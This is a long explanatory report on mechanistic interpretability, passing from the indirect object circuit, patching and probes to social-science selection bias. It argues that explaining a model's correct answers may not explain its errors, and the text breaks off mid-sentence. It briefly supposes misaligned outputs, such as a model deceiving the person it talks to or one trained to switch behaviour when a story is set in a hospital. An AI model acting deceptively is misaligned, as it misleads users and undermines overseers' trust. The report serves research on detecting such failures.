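# Why interpretability studies of correct behaviour may say little about misbehaviour

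## What interpretability studies explain, and what counts as misbehaviour

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Its developers design the training process, but they almost never know how the trained network turns a prompt into a response. Interpretability researchers examine the network's internal activity to find out. Those working in mechanistic interpretability, the branch relevant here, try to identify the steps of the computation in enough detail to predict or change what the model does.

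Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace this branch of interpretability to the question "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" Earlier researchers asked why a model made a particular decision, a question that applies to both good and bad decisions. Researchers who ask the newer question assume that the model solved the problem. Sharkey and colleagues also want the field to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour, and an explanation of how a model succeeds is useful for that only to the extent that it helps explain how the model fails.

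### The indirect object task

An English speaker would continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers call this task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small does it. This OpenAI language model has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. The task is still a standard test case. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), for example, uses it on GPT-2 small and five models of the same design.

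The explanation concerns the model's attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 144, in 12 layers of 12. A model of this type handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attention head moves information from one position in the row to another. To "attend" to a token is to read from its position. Wang and colleagues found heads that carry out three steps:

1. Duplicate Token Heads operate at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the token has occurred before, and where. Two further groups, Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads, deliver much the same signal by a longer route.
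2. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) operate at the end of the prompt. They pick up this signal and pass it to the Name Mover Heads, which then attend less to either "John".
3. Name Mover Heads, also at the end, attend to the names in the sentence and raise the score of whichever name they attend to. With "John" suppressed, that is mostly "Mary".

The full explanation covers 26 heads in seven groups, including two that complicate the explanation. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes. Backup Name Mover Heads do little until someone disables the ordinary Name Movers, and then they take over.

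The scores are logits, the numbers a model assigns to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. On 100,000 prompts, the right name outscored the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, and its logit was 3.56 higher on average. The margin is the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens.

### The tools and their vocabulary

The 26 heads form a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, which means replacing the activity of the other components with a neutral or unrelated value. Wang and colleagues replaced each outside head's output with its average over similar sentences that contain three different names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about who appears twice. They left the model's other main components, the multi-layer perceptrons, alone.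 Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, with the rest ablated, matches the full model. Here the circuit kept 87 per cent of the average score gap. Because the model gets nearly all of these prompts right, that average gives little information about the ones it gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that the same circuit misses most of the model's errors.

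Patching is more selective than ablation. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies one component's activity from the first run into the second. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in": the components that shift the answer from Rome to Paris are the ones that deal with the landmark. Some experiments patch a single connection between two components and leave every other route alone, a technique called path patching. The effect of any such intervention is a simple difference. If *m* is a measure of the output, such as the score gap, and *V* a component, then Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define its indirect effect as

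*m*(*V* at its natural value) − *m*(*V* set to another value),

with the prompt unchanged.

Copying activity from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original activity was necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. If a behaviour needs both components A and B, restoring A alone does not bring it back, but disrupting A alone destroys it. If either component is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, and disrupting A alone leaves it intact. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result is evidence only about the kind of prompt used in the experiment.

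Heads are large units, and a single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore work with features, units of activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept. They usually extract features with an auxiliary network such as a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. A direction is a line in the space of the model's possible running states along which some property varies, such as readiness to refuse a request. In GPT-2 small, this space has 768 dimensions, because the running state at each position in the text is a list of 768 numbers.

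A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal activity. It can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, demonstrate this difference on the indirect object task. They gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts and trained a probe to distinguish the prompts on which it failed from those on which it succeeded. The probe reached an AUC of 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys" and was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that phrase. Removing (ablating) the feature did not fix these failures, and accuracy on the 45 prompts fell from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent.

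An attribution graph shows which of a model's features influenced each other and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs on a "replacement model", which substitutes more readable components for parts of the original, so each graph is a hypothesis that still needs testing in the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested one for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and replacing the Texas features with California ones made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento". The original graphs didn't show why attention heads attend where they do, and *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a method for explaining this.

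### Three kinds of failure

"Misbehaviour" covers at least three different things, and the plain word failure will do for all of them.

The simplest kind of misbehaviour is a wrong answer, where the task has a correct response and the model gives another. The number of wrong answers depends on the scoring. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, and the model was wrong 0.7 per cent of the time. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write freely and required the first word to be the right name, and it was wrong on about 20 per cent of prompts. They describe this as in line with the earlier result, but it is not, because the two tests measure different things (the prompts also differed somewhat). Under free writing, a continuation such as "the" or "his" counts as a failure even where it is good English. A study of "errors on the indirect object task" might therefore concern cases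 where the model ranks the wrong name above the right one, or cases where it ranks another word above both names, and there is no reason to expect one explanation to cover the two kinds of error.

A model can fail at refusal by complying with a request that its developers trained it to refuse, or by refusing a harmless one. Correctness here depends on the developer's policy, so the same response can be right under one developer's rules and a failure under another's. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model's refusal depends on a concept of toxicity or on something that often accompanies toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. Both would produce the same correct refusals on an ordinary test set, so we cannot tell from those refusals alone which one the model relies on. A model that relies on the mention of a group would also refuse innocent questions that mention it, and might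 comply with harmful requests that do not.

Misaligned outputs are those in which the model pursues something its developers or users did not want, as when it deceives the person it is talking to. Unlike the other two kinds of misbehaviour, they can occur when the model's abilities are intact. Suppose someone trained GPT-2 small to name the giver instead of the recipient whenever the story takes place in a hospital. The model could detect the repeated name exactly as before, then use that result to choose the name instead of ruling it out. Its output would be an error on the original task, even though the model had correctly carried out a different one. A deceptive answer can likewise depend on accurate recall of the truth, so a study showing that a model's mechanisms for recalling facts work properly is not evidence that the model is honest. Looking for a broken mechanism may therefore be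 the wrong way to explain misaligned outputs.

### Four relations between a failure and the mechanism of success

If researchers have a sound account of the mechanism a model uses to get a task right, a given failure could relate to that mechanism in one of four ways. The mechanism may process bad input in the usual way. It may run properly but be outweighed by something else. It may not run. Or a different mechanism may produce the output.

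Patching can distinguish these four relations if there is a prompt on which the model fails and a similar prompt on which it succeeds, such as the same sentence with a different object. In their pure forms, the relations predict the following.

| Relation | Copy the mechanism's activity from the successful run into the failing run | Ablate the mechanism in the failing run | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
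| Bad input | The right answer returns | The wrong answer loses support | Correcting only the signals that feed the mechanism repairs the answer |
| Outweighed | Little changes, because the activity was already right | The wrong answer's lead grows | Ablating the rival components repairs the answer |
| Not running | The right answer returns | Little changes | Ablating the mechanism in the successful run causes a similar failure |
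| Different mechanism | The right answer may not return | Little changes | Copying the other components' activity into the successful run causes the failure there |

Bad input is the relation with the clearest demonstration on the indirect object task. The S-Inhibition Heads pass on two signals about the repeated name, one for its position and one for its identity. Wang and colleagues patched in the output of these heads from sentences where the two people had swapped roles. The average score gap went from 3.55 to −3.16: the Name Movers now copied "John", nearly as firmly as they had copied "Mary". Across six combinations of intact, scrambled and inverted signals, the gap came close to

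2.31 × *P* + 0.99 × *T*,

where *P* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and *T* is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted identity signal. Nothing was wrong with the Name Movers themselves.

The same group used their knowledge of the circuit to provoke errors in ordinary text. If the model depends on detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause errors. Inserting "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4 per cent. This fits the bad-input relation, though Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand what happens on these prompts, where the S-Inhibition Heads also attend to the second "Mary".

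The best evidence on unprovoked errors comes from Zhang and colleagues, who traced 137 of them. When they fed only the altered S-Inhibition signal to the Name Movers of the published circuit, it chose the wrong name in 120 cases. Much of the alteration came from the object in the sentence. When they replaced the information that certain heads had read from a word like "bone" with what those heads would have read from "snack", 107 of the 137 errors were corrected. These proportions may not hold for the other errors in the test set, because the 137 are the ones, out of 225, that an enlarged circuit reproduced and the original did not. The heads that read the object lie outside the published circuit, so one could say either that the circuit received bad input or that the published account left out part of the mechanism, depending on where one draws the circuit's boundary.

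That boundary also makes it easy to diagnose the outweighed relation by mistake. With only two names to choose from, a circuit that fails to reproduce the model's error must be giving the right answer. This result fits two explanations equally well. Either the circuit also favoured "Mary" in the full model and other components outweighed it, or those components sent misleading signals into the circuit, and ablating them removed those signals. Path patching can distinguish between the two, since it can carry a component's influence straight to the final scores or only into the circuit. In 120 of the errors that Zhang and colleagues traced, the route into the circuit was enough by itself to produce the wrong name.

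Backup heads make the third relation harder to identify. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Movers at once, the score gap fell by only 5 per cent because other heads compensated, even though the Name Movers had been active before. So if ablating a mechanism in a failing run changes little, the mechanism may have been idle, or other components may have replaced it. Distinguishing the two also requires checking the mechanism's activity before the ablation.

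Something always produces the output, so the difference between a mechanism failing to run and a different mechanism running is partly one of degree. If the indirect object circuit is inactive and the model picks whichever name is more common in English, the result is little more than a default, probably chosen by a small margin. A different mechanism in the full sense is a set of components that produces this particular failure and would produce it again if someone patched it into a successful run. In that case, even a perfect account of the success circuit would not describe the failure. Misaligned outputs are the obvious candidates, though they need not all be of this type. A model that deceives a user because it mistook a real request for role-play is running its usual mechanism on bad input.

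## The statistical argument against studying only successes

Distinguishing between these relations requires a prompt on which the model fails. A researcher who has collected only correct answers has no such prompt, and has selected cases by their outcome. Political scientists call this "selecting on the dependent variable" and have argued about it since around 1990, because many of them study revolutions by looking only at revolutions, or economic growth by looking only at countries that grew. Part of their argument does not apply to neural networks.

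### Five fast-growing economies

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, imagines seven developing countries, A to G, of which A and B grew fastest. A researcher studies only A and B and finds that both have some factor X. To conclude that X made them grow faster, the researcher has to assume that C to G have less of it. If those countries have just as much, X does not distinguish A and B from them. Studying A and B alone shows what they have in common, which is "only half the information needed".

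Geddes's main example is the claim that repressing labour helps an economy grow, for instance by attracting foreign investment or by keeping skilled labour cheap for exporters. Several scholars drew this conclusion from Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast while their governments kept workers' organisations under tight control. Geddes tested the claim on a wider set of countries. She scored labour repression in each from 1 (free unions and regular legal strikes) to 4 (unions banned or wholly controlled, strikes nearly impossible, or severe violence against workers), and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982.

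Whether labour repression went with faster growth depended on which countries were included. Within East Asia, the more repressive countries did grow faster, and differences in repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth (r² = .56). Across all the developing countries in the sample, slow-growing countries repressed labour about as often as fast-growing ones. There r² was .07 and the slope was slightly negative. Among the countries at least as advanced as South Korea, r² was .01.

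Nobody chose the East Asian sample for its growth rates. But East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year over the period, against 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa, so choosing the region was almost the same as selecting for high growth. Similarly, a researcher who writes prompts as short, clean sentences with common names may end up with almost only successes, even without looking at the model's answers before choosing the prompts.

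Geddes leaves open the possibility that repression affects growth. Her measure is rough, and she says that adding control variables might reveal a relationship that the simple comparison misses. She also thinks studies of selected cases are ideal for working out how something comes about and for suggesting possible causes, but she objects to treating them as tests.

### What truncation does to an estimate

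The five economies all sit at one end of the range. A milder problem arises when the cases do differ in their outcomes, but only over part of the range. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, call this truncation: keeping only the cases above, or below, some value of the outcome. In their made-up example, the best line through all the cases is

*y* = 15.5 + 0.77*x*,

so each extra point on the cause *x* goes with 0.77 more on the outcome *y*. When they keep only the cases with an outcome of 120 or more, the slope drops to .18.

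It drops because the cut-off affects cases with low *x* more than cases with high *x*. For a case with *x* = 100, the line predicts an outcome of 92.5, so the case stays in the sample only if other factors raise its outcome by at least 27.5. For a case with *x* = 160, the line predicts 138.7, and the case stays in even if other factors lower its outcome by 18. The surviving cases with low *x* are therefore unusually lucky in other respects, while those with high *x* are closer to ordinary. This luck offsets much of the effect of the difference in *x*, so *x* seems to matter less than it does.

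King, Keohane and Verba (1994) give a more everyday example in *Determining What to Observe*, a chapter of their textbook on research design. A business student wants to know how much an accounting course adds to a graduate's starting salary. Each course actually adds about $10,000, but the student studies only graduates who started on at least $100,000, and so concludes that it adds about $5,000. If the student knows the direction of the bias, they can still reasonably treat $5,000 as a lower bound.

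Collier and Mahoney argue that a researcher who cares only about the high scorers still needs the low scorers. They pick out two cases, A and B, near the bottom and top of the truncated sample. Judged by the flattened line, *x* explains little of the difference between them, but judged by the line through all the cases, it explains the whole difference, because A and B lie equally far above that line. If this carries over to interpretability, a researcher who wants to know only why a model is more confident on one correct answer than on another could still learn something from its errors.

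Collier and Mahoney argue that studying each case more closely does not remove the bias. Detailed work on a high-scoring case will reveal more of the factors behind its score, but those factors still played an unusually large part in that case. They also warn that, because case studies are good at finding new explanations, someone who studies extreme cases will probably find the unusual combination of factors that made them extreme, and may then apply it to all other cases.

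Collier and Mahoney give an example from research on military deterrence. Alexander George and Richard Smoke studied crises in which American deterrence had failed, found that complicated considerations were at work, and at a couple of points used this finding against the general theory of deterrence. Collier and Mahoney admire the study but point out that failures would probably look complicated even if the theory were right. The same caution applies to studying only a model's most spectacular failures.

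Truncation normally weakens a relationship between two variables, so it does not explain why Geddes found a stronger one in the fast-growing region than in the developing world as a whole. Collier and Mahoney suspect that her result is largely due to which countries she compared and how she scored them. Three of her seven East Asian countries appear to be missing from the comparison of more advanced economies. Collier and Mahoney would also rescore Chile and Argentina, where they think a strong labour movement contributed to a crisis and the repression came afterwards. With such changes, they expect the wider comparison to show a substantial positive correlation as well. Her figures are therefore weak evidence about labour and growth, but her point about countries A to G is a matter of logic and does not depend on them.

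### A thousand prompts

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 prompts correctly. A researcher who looks only at those 900 finds that one attention head was active in 855 of them, or 95 per cent. The two invented models below both fit this finding.

| | Correct answers (both models) | Errors, model A | Accuracy, model A | Errors, model B | Accuracy, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head active | 855 | 95 | 90% | 20 | 97.7% |
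| Head inactive | 45 | 5 | 90% | 80 | 36% |
| All prompts | 900 | 100 | 90% | 100 | 90% |

In model A, the head is active just as often in errors as in correct answers. Accuracy is 90 per cent whether or not the head is active, so checking it would not help predict which prompts will fail. In model B, the head is usually inactive when the model errs, and an inactive head is a good warning sign. The head is active equally often in the two models' correct answers, so a researcher who studies only those answers cannot use this frequency to tell which model they have.

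The head could still be essential in model A. Suppose ablating it turns 800 of the 855 correct answers into errors. The other 55 remain, along with the 45 that the model got right with the head inactive, so accuracy falls from 90 per cent to about 10 (a little more if the ablation happens to repair some errors). The model needs the head for most of its correct answers, but the head's activity does not explain which prompts fail.

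Some other factor must separate the 95 errors from the 855 correct answers. In the traced errors on the indirect object task, that factor was often the object in the sentence. A researcher who studied the Name Mover Heads only on prompts the model answered correctly could describe them accurately without finding this problem.

Whether the ablation result counts as an explanation depends on the question. Collier and Mahoney borrow the term "contrast space" from Alan Garfinkel, who used it for the alternatives to what happened that are implicit in a question. One question is why the model answered "Mary" on this prompt when it would have answered "John" without the head. Ablation addresses this directly by comparing the original run with an altered run of the same prompt. Another question is why the model got this prompt right and that one wrong. A sample without failures cannot answer this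 second question because it lacks the cases needed for the comparison.

Model A also fits the view, held by the physicist Ernst Mach in *Knowledge and Error* (1905), that knowledge and error come from the same mental sources and only success separates them. Some safety researchers take the same view of accidents, which they attribute to the ordinary ways of working that usually produce good results. This is a reason to study success, since an account of the shared source will also be true of the failures. But a shared source can't explain why some cases succeed and others fail, so the researcher has to look elsewhere for the difference. In model B, most of the errors don't share a source with the successes, and a researcher would have to examine some of those errors to find that out.

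### What ablation changes

Political scientists worry so much about truncation because they usually have to infer causes from the way things vary together. Seawright (2018), in *Beyond Mill*, sets out the definition of a causal effect that now dominates quantitative social science. For a case *i*, the effect is

*Y*(*i*, treated) − *Y*(*i*, untreated),

the outcome with the supposed cause present minus the outcome with it absent. For a country, only one of these ever happens. France either had its revolution under foreign threat or it did not, and nobody can run 1789 again without the threat.

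Researchers can run the same prompt with and without a head ablated and observe both outcomes. They calculate the head's effect on that prompt from those two runs alone, so leaving failures out of the sample cannot bias it the way the cut-off at 120 biased the slope. King, Keohane and Verba distinguish between control over which cases are studied and control over the value the supposed cause takes in each. Interpretability researchers have the second kind of control over any prompt they like, but they can still choose their prompts badly.

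Findings from correct answers alone can be severely limited in scope. For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 prompts correctly, and ablating one attention head breaks 30 of the correct answers but fixes 60 of the errors. Over all 1,000 prompts, accuracy rises from 90 to 93 per cent. On the 900 correct prompts alone, accuracy falls from 100 to 96.7 per cent, so the head looks useful even though it lowers the model's overall accuracy.

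An ablation test scored by accuracy on prompts the model already answers correctly can never reveal that a component causes errors, because those answers can only stay right or become wrong. Measuring the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers is better, because the gap can widen as well as narrow, but the data would still omit the 60 repairs. The figure of 96.7 per cent is accurate for the 900 prompts but misleading when applied to the other 100.

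Ordinary truncation is a problem again when researchers measure correlations instead of intervening. Suppose someone plots how strongly a head attends to the right name against the score gap between the two names, using only prompts on which the model was right. This cuts off the data at a gap of zero, which should flatten the slope just as the cut-off at 120 did. How much it flattens depends on how many prompts fall below the cut-off. GPT-2 small rarely ranks the wrong name first, so dropping those prompts would usually change little, but the distortion could be large on a task where a model is right half the time.

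Close study of single cases is also more useful in interpretability than in politics, because researchers can check an attribution graph of one correct answer by intervening on the model, which can establish what caused that answer. But adding detail to the graph does not show whether the same features were active, or had the same effects, when the model got a similar prompt wrong.

### When a sample of successes is enough

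Collier and Mahoney think some studies don't need to cover the full range of outcomes. They worry about causal heterogeneity, where the same factor has different effects in different groups of cases. Pooling such groups may produce an average that describes none of them. They think it is unrealistic to expect researchers with few cases to compare across such groups, and would accept a narrower sample even at the risk of some selection bias.

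Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) traced the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly to military pressure from abroad. Geddes tested this against nine Latin American countries that she judged to meet the other conditions in Skocpol's theory. She found seven defeats in war, each involving invasion or lost territory, that were not followed by revolution within twenty years, and two revolutions without such a defeat. Only Bolivia, which was defeated in 1935 and had a revolution by 1952, fitted the theory. But Skocpol had limited her argument to wealthy agrarian states that had never been colonies, and had explicitly excluded Mexico, Bolivia and Cuba. Collier and Mahoney conclude that Geddes may have found different causes of revolution in Latin America rather than bias in Skocpol's study.

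Language models may well fail in very different ways. A wrong name and a deliberate deception could have so little in common that looking for one explanation of both would be a mistake. A researcher can therefore defend studying only correct answers, as long as the conclusions are also limited to correct answers.

In *The Competitive Advantage of Nations* (1990), Michael Porter studied ten countries, all successful in international trade or becoming so, and claimed that the patterns he found held much more widely. King, Keohane and Verba object that he could not know whether the same conditions also accompany failure. Collier and Mahoney think this is not quite fair, since Porter did compare successful and unsuccessful industries within his ten countries. They argue instead that anything that makes a whole economy competitive will seem less important in a sample without uncompetitive economies.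 An interpretability researcher who picks a task the model is good at and includes its few errors has much the same problem, because the sample contains failed prompts but no tasks the model is bad at.

A claim that the causes differ also needs evidence. Breen, Choi and Holm (2015), in *Heterogeneous Causal Effects and Sample Selection Bias*, warn that researchers can easily mistake selection bias for a real difference in effects between groups. In their example, people who get more schooling may already differ from those who get less. If those differences vary from group to group, education can seem to raise earnings more for some groups even when its true effect is the same for all. Collier and Mahoney similarly leave open whether the special causes that researchers find in extreme cases are real or result from how they chose the cases. With a language model, researchers can at least perform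 the same ablation on correct answers and on errors and compare the effects.

Selecting on the outcome is the right way to test a claim that one thing is necessary for another. Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, a Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, points out that if X is necessary for Y, then Y never happens without X. The obvious test is to collect cases of Y and check whether X was present in all of them. Dion reads the work on labour repression this way. If the claim was that fast growth is impossible without repression, then it was right to look at fast-growing countries, and repressive countries that stagnated are no evidence against it.

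Such a test can need surprisingly few cases. Suppose that the odds are even at the start between two hypotheses: that X is necessary for Y, and that X merely happens to be present in a share *q* of the cases of Y. After *n* cases of Y, all with X present, the probability that X is necessary is

1 / (1 + *qⁿ*).

If X would be present half the time anyway (*q* = .5), a single case raises the probability from .50 to .67, and five raise it to .97. If X would be present nine times out of ten anyway (*q* = .9), reaching .95 takes 28 cases (Dion's table gives 29).

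In the invented models, the head is active in 95 per cent of correct answers. The strict claim is already false for this head, because the model got 45 prompts right with it inactive. Even if the first few dozen correct answers had all involved the head, they would have been weak evidence for the claim. In model A the head is active 95 per cent of the time whether the answer is right or wrong, and with *q* at .95 the formula requires 58 cases in a row. A researcher would have to look at some errors to know that the head is active so often in general.

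Seawright (2002) argues more broadly in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation* that every case in a carefully defined population helps to test a claim of necessity, including those where the outcome did not occur. When he reanalysed two well-known studies, sampling from all relevant cases gave more confidence in the hypothesis than sampling only cases with the outcome.

Researchers can learn something about failure from correct answers alone. If they ablate a component and establish that the model cannot get a certain kind of prompt right without it, they know the model will fail on those prompts whenever the component does not run. They will not learn how often the component does not run, or why the model fails when the component is running, as it was in 95 of model A's 100 errors.

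Seawright wrote in 2018 that others had disputed the criticisms made by Geddes and by King, Keohane and Verba, and that specialists in qualitative methods no longer gave those criticisms sustained attention. He is pessimistic about comparing a few cases, but for a different reason. Comparing a case that has the supposed cause with one that lacks it works only if both would have had the same outcome without the cause. He tries this on two conservative American billionaires, David Koch and John Menard, and finds too many differences that might matter, even though the men have a great deal in common. He allows that careful laboratory work can make two chemical samples nearly interchangeable. Two prompts that differ by one word are closer to the chemical samples than to the billionaires, and researchers can also patch activity between them to check which difference mattered.

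## Which examples interpretability studies keep and which they drop

How far this argument applies to interpretability depends on how researchers choose their prompts, which they usually describe in methods sections and appendices. Some of the best-known studies drop every wrong answer, while others keep them but have so few that they barely affect the results.

### What seven studies kept

The table below covers two studies of the indirect object task that the report has already described, and five others. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences about how long something lasted, such as a war that ran from the year 1732 "to the year 17", and looked for the components that make the model continue with a number above 32. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*,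 searched for the components that supply facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters, such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied the steps by which GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J retrieve such facts.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. One of its tracks tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The remaining entry is the Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that produced the Dallas graph.

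| Study | Prompts | Filter | Main measure | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 15 templates with random names, places and objects | None | Average score gap between the two names | About 700 of 100,000 |
| Hanna and colleagues | One template, 120 nouns, 10,000 sentences | None | Average probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones | No count, but at most about 530 |
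| Meng and colleagues | Facts from their CounterFact data set | The model names the right object | Average change in the right object's probability | None of 1,000 |
| Geva and colleagues | Facts from CounterFact | The model's next word is right | Change in the predicted word's probability | None of 1,209 (GPT-2 XL) or 1,199 (GPT-J) |
| Mueller and colleagues, intermediate results | Sums, multiple-choice questions, indirect object sentences | The model is right on the prompt and on every altered version used | For most tasks, how often an intervention has the predicted result | None |
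| Anthropic's attribution graphs | Prompts that interested the researchers | The highlighted graphs are ones that gave insight | Interventions on single prompts | No error rate |
| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 300 indirect object prompts | None | Whether the first word is the right name | About 61 |

The limit of 530 for the greater-than task follows from two figures in the paper. Valid years received 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones on average, with a standard deviation of 19.3. If that is the spread across sentences, a sentence on which the model favours invalid years lies at least 4.23 standard deviations below the average. By Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at most

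1 / (1 + 4.23²) = 5.3 per cent

of the sentences can lie that far down. The true number may be much smaller.

### Keeping only correct answers

Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL continue a large number of factual prompts. They kept those where it produced the right object before any other capitalised word, and sampled 1,000. Even on these, the model gave the right object an average probability of only 27.0 per cent. Geva and colleagues followed the same procedure, and some later researchers include correct prediction in their description of the method. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023), for example, defines the method for a "correctly-predicted" pair of prompt and answer.

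The benchmark's filter is stricter. One of its tests runs a model on 17 + 25 but replaces the activity that supposedly represents the carry with the corresponding activity from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the method has found the right activity, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. Mueller and colleagues use a pair of sums only if the model gets both right. Gemma-2 2B, one of the models they tested, got 65 per cent of additions right, so the filter removes at least 35 per cent of its sums. If errors on the two sums were independent, only 0.65², or 42 per cent, of the pairs would remain. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining failures as a possible extension.

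### Choosing templates the model finds easy

Researchers can also end up with few errors by choosing an easy task. Mueller and colleagues say the indirect object task has been studied so much because even small models do well on it. Hanna and colleagues designed their sentence to suit a model that is poor at mathematics. They also left out years that GPT-2's tokenizer normally encodes as a single token, such as 1700, because the model would never be given "17" followed by "00" in ordinary text. This precaution is sensible, but it limits the results to the remaining years.

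Hanna and colleagues then tried other templates, and GPT-2 small failed on some of them. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it should continue with a number below 32, but it favoured higher ones. It made the same mistake with years BC, where the numbers should go down. In both cases it used the circuit they had found on the original sentence, a task the model does well, so that circuit explained these errors too.

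The greater-than circuit did not explain all of the model's failures. For "1732 is smaller than 17", the model could have used that circuit to get the right answer, but it always repeated the starting number, here 32, and relied on an entirely different set of components. These comparisons were mostly qualitative, but they show that changing the template can produce two quite different kinds of failure. The original 10,000 sentences could not have revealed either kind.

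### Averaging over prompts

A study can keep the model's errors in its data and still miss how the model behaves on them if it averages over all examples. Suppose that on each of the 700 or so errors in Wang and colleagues' data, the model favoured the wrong name by 1 and the circuit favoured the right name by 1. The circuit would fail to reproduce the model's answer on every error, yet its average gap between the two names' scores would differ from the model's by only 0.014. The circuit's average gap actually fell short of the model's by 0.46, more than thirty times as much.

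Averages can also mislead about correct answers. Suppose ablating a head lowers the score gap by 4 on 70 prompts and raises it by 1 on 30. The gap falls by 2.5 on average, which suggests that the head helps, but it hurts performance on 30 of the 100 prompts. The population-statistics illusion is mistaking a statistic about a set of prompts for a description of each one. More prompts would make the average more precise, but it still wouldn't describe any single prompt, so it is better to plot the individual effects.

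Meng and colleagues examined individual prompts as well as averages. On average, the last token of the subject's name mattered most. But when the model gave the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the important word was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". When it gave the place where Madame de Montesson died, the important word was "Madame". In at least one other case, no token in the name stood out.

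The best location also varied between prompts. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's name, which reduced the right object's probability from 27.0 to 8.47 per cent. They then restored the output of ten neighbouring multi-layer perceptrons at one position. Using the single best location for all the prompts raised the probability to 15.0 per cent on average, while choosing the best location for each prompt raised it to 23.6 per cent. Some of that difference is luck, because the highest of many noisy results is usually too high.

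Similarly, Geva and colleagues describe a three-step mechanism in which the last step is attention heads extracting the answer from the model's representation of the subject. The predictions they examined were all correct, and they saw this extraction in about 70 per cent of them, so the three-step account leaves out part of what happens even when the model succeeds.

One alternative to averaging is to look for a separate circuit for each prompt, as Wu and Barez (2026) did in *Query Circuits*. At first this worked worse. When limited to 1,000 of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, a circuit for the whole indirect object task recovered roughly 65 per cent of the model's overall performance, but circuits for single prompts recovered less than 50 per cent on average. Wu and Barez think the scores they used to choose connections are noisy on one prompt, and that averaging removes some of the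 noise. In one case, the circuit they found for a prompt failed, but those for paraphrases of it worked. So failing to find a good circuit for an unusual prompt is weak evidence that the model handles it differently.

Generating several candidate circuits and keeping the best gave better results. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, circuits with 1.3 per cent of a model's connections recovered about 60 per cent of its performance on average.

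Wu and Barez also had to change how they scored a circuit. The usual score is

(*circuit* − *corrupted*) / (*model* − *corrupted*),

where each term measures how strongly the right answer is favoured, and "corrupted" is the model's result on a prompt without the key information. On one marketing question, the model gave the right option less probability than the average wrong one (a difference of −0.04), the corrupted result was −0.16, and the circuit's was +0.10. The usual score is 2.15, as if the circuit had recovered more than twice the model's performance, when in fact it had departed from the model's mistake. Their replacement penalises a circuit equally for doing better or worse than the model, and gives this one zero. One of the benchmark's two circuit measures works on the same principle. A few researchers also include errors when they search for the circuit.

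### Publishing the clean cases

Anthropic's "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which includes the Dallas graph, reports that its method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the highlighted examples are successes. Success here means that the method worked, so a clear graph of a wrong answer could still be included. But if wrong answers tend to produce messier graphs, fewer of them will appear among the published examples. Separate success rates for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong would help show whether this happens.

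### The case for filtering

Researchers have a good reason to drop errors: they cannot locate a computation on prompts where it does not happen. Mueller and colleagues say that a model should generally be able to do a task well before a mechanistic analysis of it is meaningful. In Meng and colleagues' method, the effect of restoring an internal state is

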